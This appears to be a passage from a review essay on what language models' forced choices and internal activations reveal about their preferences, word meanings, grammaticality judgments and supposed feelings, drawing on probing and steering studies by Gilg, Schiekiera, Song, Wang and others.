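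A probe could achieve this by recognising what a task is about rather than how the model values it. If a model generally prefers maths to marketing, the topic alone predicts many of its choices. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. The second probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes trained on the models' own activations. Topic therefore probably does not explain the whole result, though a better encoder might narrow the gap.

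The team also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Under the default assistant role, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than matched harmless ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The text encoder received the same conversations but still scored harmful tasks lower, by 3.23 points in the assistant role and 1.01 in the evil role. In another test, an instruction to lie did reverse the encoder's ranking of true and false statements, so it could detect some changes of role from the text.

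Gilg and colleagues used steering to test whether the direction causally affects choices. They added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, and ran every pair in both orders. The change was at most 6 per cent of the average size of the activations. Across this range, the share of valid responses choosing the favoured task went from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The team chose the range after seeing results, and a quarter of the 150 pairs contained a task used earlier to select the layer. The exact percentages may therefore be slightly optimistic, but neither point could plausibly produce an effect this large.

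The direction learned from the assistant's choices also carried over to other characters. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's utilities, even though those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that only reproduced the assistant's ranking should have failed to predict them. Steering changed the choices of all six characters tested, on average from about 5 to 95 per cent.

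Gilg and colleagues infer that the models have an *evaluative representation*, an internal signal of how favourable something is to the model in its current role. This inference has much better support than choices alone could give, because the measured signal predicts choices, changes with the role and can be used to steer the model. In Gemma, adding a signal can control which task the model chooses, which is hard to explain if the measured preferences come only from the answer letters.

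Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices even better. A probe trained on Qwen's usual role also failed to predict the preferences of a version trained to be sadistic, so the signal the characters share may depend on creating them with prompts. Directions at right angles to each other could predict the utilities equally well, so this one isn't unique. It also separates true statements from false ones, and may represent something broader than preference, such as approval. Being able to steer which task a model picks also doesn't imply that the model will work harder for a preferred reward.

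### How much of the internal structure choices recover

Testing a direction with steering requires access to the model's activations, but a tester of a closed model has only its answers. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much such answers reveal about how a model organises word meanings internally.

They tested eight open models on 5,000 English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given one noun with sixteen others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 such questions, which together paired it with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model wrote five words associated with a noun, 126 times for each noun. They treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar answers, then compared these similarities with the similarities between the model's activations for the nouns.

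| Source of word similarities | Average correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |

Forced choices recovered much more than free associations did, probably because the task makes the model compare every word with the same set of alternatives, whereas free associations are spread across a huge vocabulary. Still, a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in similarity.

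Much of the recovered structure is also common to all the models. The other models' activations and two standard sets of word representations together explained 56.9 per cent of the variation for new words. Adding the model's own forced choices raised this by only about 2 points, so we learn fairly little from a model's choices in this task about how it differs from others. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that these similarities caused the choices.

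A model can also make the same choice with different internal states. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, showed models an image with a correct caption and an alternative. They kept only cases where the model rejected a wrong alternative in both orders. Just before the answer, the activations shifted more when the alternative contradicted the image than when it reworded the correct caption. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sensitivity, not of impending failure. An option with a different meaning should shift the activations somewhat, so the result isn't evidence of hidden uncertainty.

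### Do judgments about language reflect the model's own probabilities?

When a linguist asks speakers whether a sentence sounds right, the speakers are supposed to draw on their own knowledge of the language. If language models can introspect in this way, their answers should reflect the probabilities they use to produce text. Accurate answers aren't enough to show such a match, because a model could have learned the right answers from grammar books while using different knowledge to write.

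Song and colleagues devised a stricter test, comparing each model's prompted judgments with its own sentence probabilities and with those of other models. Some of the other models differed from it only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its judgments should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a model that differs only in this way.

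Models' judgments tended to match the probabilities of similar models better, but after allowing for similarity, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. Even within one model, the correlation between judgments and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text, using texts that included news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. It also found no advantage for the model's own probabilities. The pattern held for the largest open models in the study, though newer or closed models might behave differently. Song and colleagues note that earlier reports of successful introspection involved models specially trained to predict their own behaviour.

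A model's judgment may reflect something inside the model even if it agrees poorly with sentence probabilities. A sentence with a common mistake, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table", may be more probable than a long grammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, therefore searched the activations for a signal of grammaticality separate from probability.

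Researchers trained a probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe then distinguished good from bad sentences in collections judged by people, and did so better than sentence probabilities. It was worse than probabilities at telling plausible events from implausible ones, which suggests that it wasn't just measuring how likely a sentence is. Its scores also correlated only weakly with the probabilities.

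A model's judgments could therefore draw on this signal even if they don't track the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues studied models without chat training and didn't use prompted judgments as a main comparison, so their results don't test this. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes that being able to report a distinction is separate from having it. A useful next experiment would compare prompted judgments with the probe's scores, then alter the signal to see whether the judgments change.

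### What each claim needs

*From Prompts to Constructs* argues that more ambitious claims should require more evidence. Five claims that people often base on forced choices need very different amounts of further evidence.

| Claim | What choices can establish | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It distinguishes X from Y | Picks follow the difference in both orders | Controls for other differences between the options |
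| It prefers X | X wins across wordings | Choices in other tasks; a causal test if "prefers" refers to an internal state |
| It represents X | Picks vary with X | A probe that beats simpler explanations, and an intervention that changes behaviour as predicted |
| It understands X | Success on familiar items | Success on new problems and formats where known shortcuts fail |
| It feels X | A pattern that resembles a feeling | A defensible theory of feeling and evidence that the model meets its conditions |

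Choices provide the most direct support for the claim that a model distinguishes two things. If its answers reliably change with the one feature that differs, the model must have registered that feature in some form. Unchanged answers don't show that it missed the feature, since a model may register a difference without using it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model can't tell two questions apart and no answer is right for both, it must get at least one wrong. Telling them apart doesn't guarantee that it gets either right.

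Whether choices can establish a preference depends on what "preference" means. If it means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, consistent behaviour is the preference, and examining the model's internals adds an explanation of it. The donation advice that Slama and colleagues collected is good evidence of preferences in this sense. If the word means an internal evaluation that causes the choice, the tester needs evidence like that from the steering experiment in Gemma.

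Inferring understanding from choices is more contentious. Defenders of behavioural evidence point out that people attribute abilities to one another without inspecting brains. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that attributing a mental capacity to a model can be justified when it best explains the model's behaviour. On this view, a single failure is weak evidence against the capacity if another cause explains the failure better. This standard is reasonable, but it works only if the tester has seriously considered rival explanations and written items whose answers could support them.

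Critics reply that a language model may give the expected answer because its training text describes how people answer psychological tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* calls this problem *mechanistic substitution*, in which the model reaches the expected answer by a process other than the one the test is meant to detect. This explanation doesn't apply to animals, such as the rats in helplessness experiments. Testers can check for understanding with unfamiliar problems, since knowing how people describe arithmetic isn't enough to solve a new sum, but tests for feelings have no equivalent right answer to check.

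Schulz and Scheuber propose a test of how far text alone could explain a result. Before an experiment, other language models predict what a person would answer after reading the same material. If they correctly predict the direction and size of the effect, the result can't show whether the tested model shares a psychological process with people or is continuing familiar text.

They applied the test to an earlier study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read traumatic stories and fell after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted both changes. The scores could therefore have changed without an anxiety-like state in GPT-4, but this doesn't prove that it lacked one, because such a state would lead to the same prediction. None of the 43 studies they audited, which applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, had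 ruled out that its results could arise without such a state.

Internal evidence narrows the possibilities but doesn't establish that a model feels anything either. Gilg and colleagues note that some theories treat evaluative representations as necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad. They don't claim that language models have such experiences.
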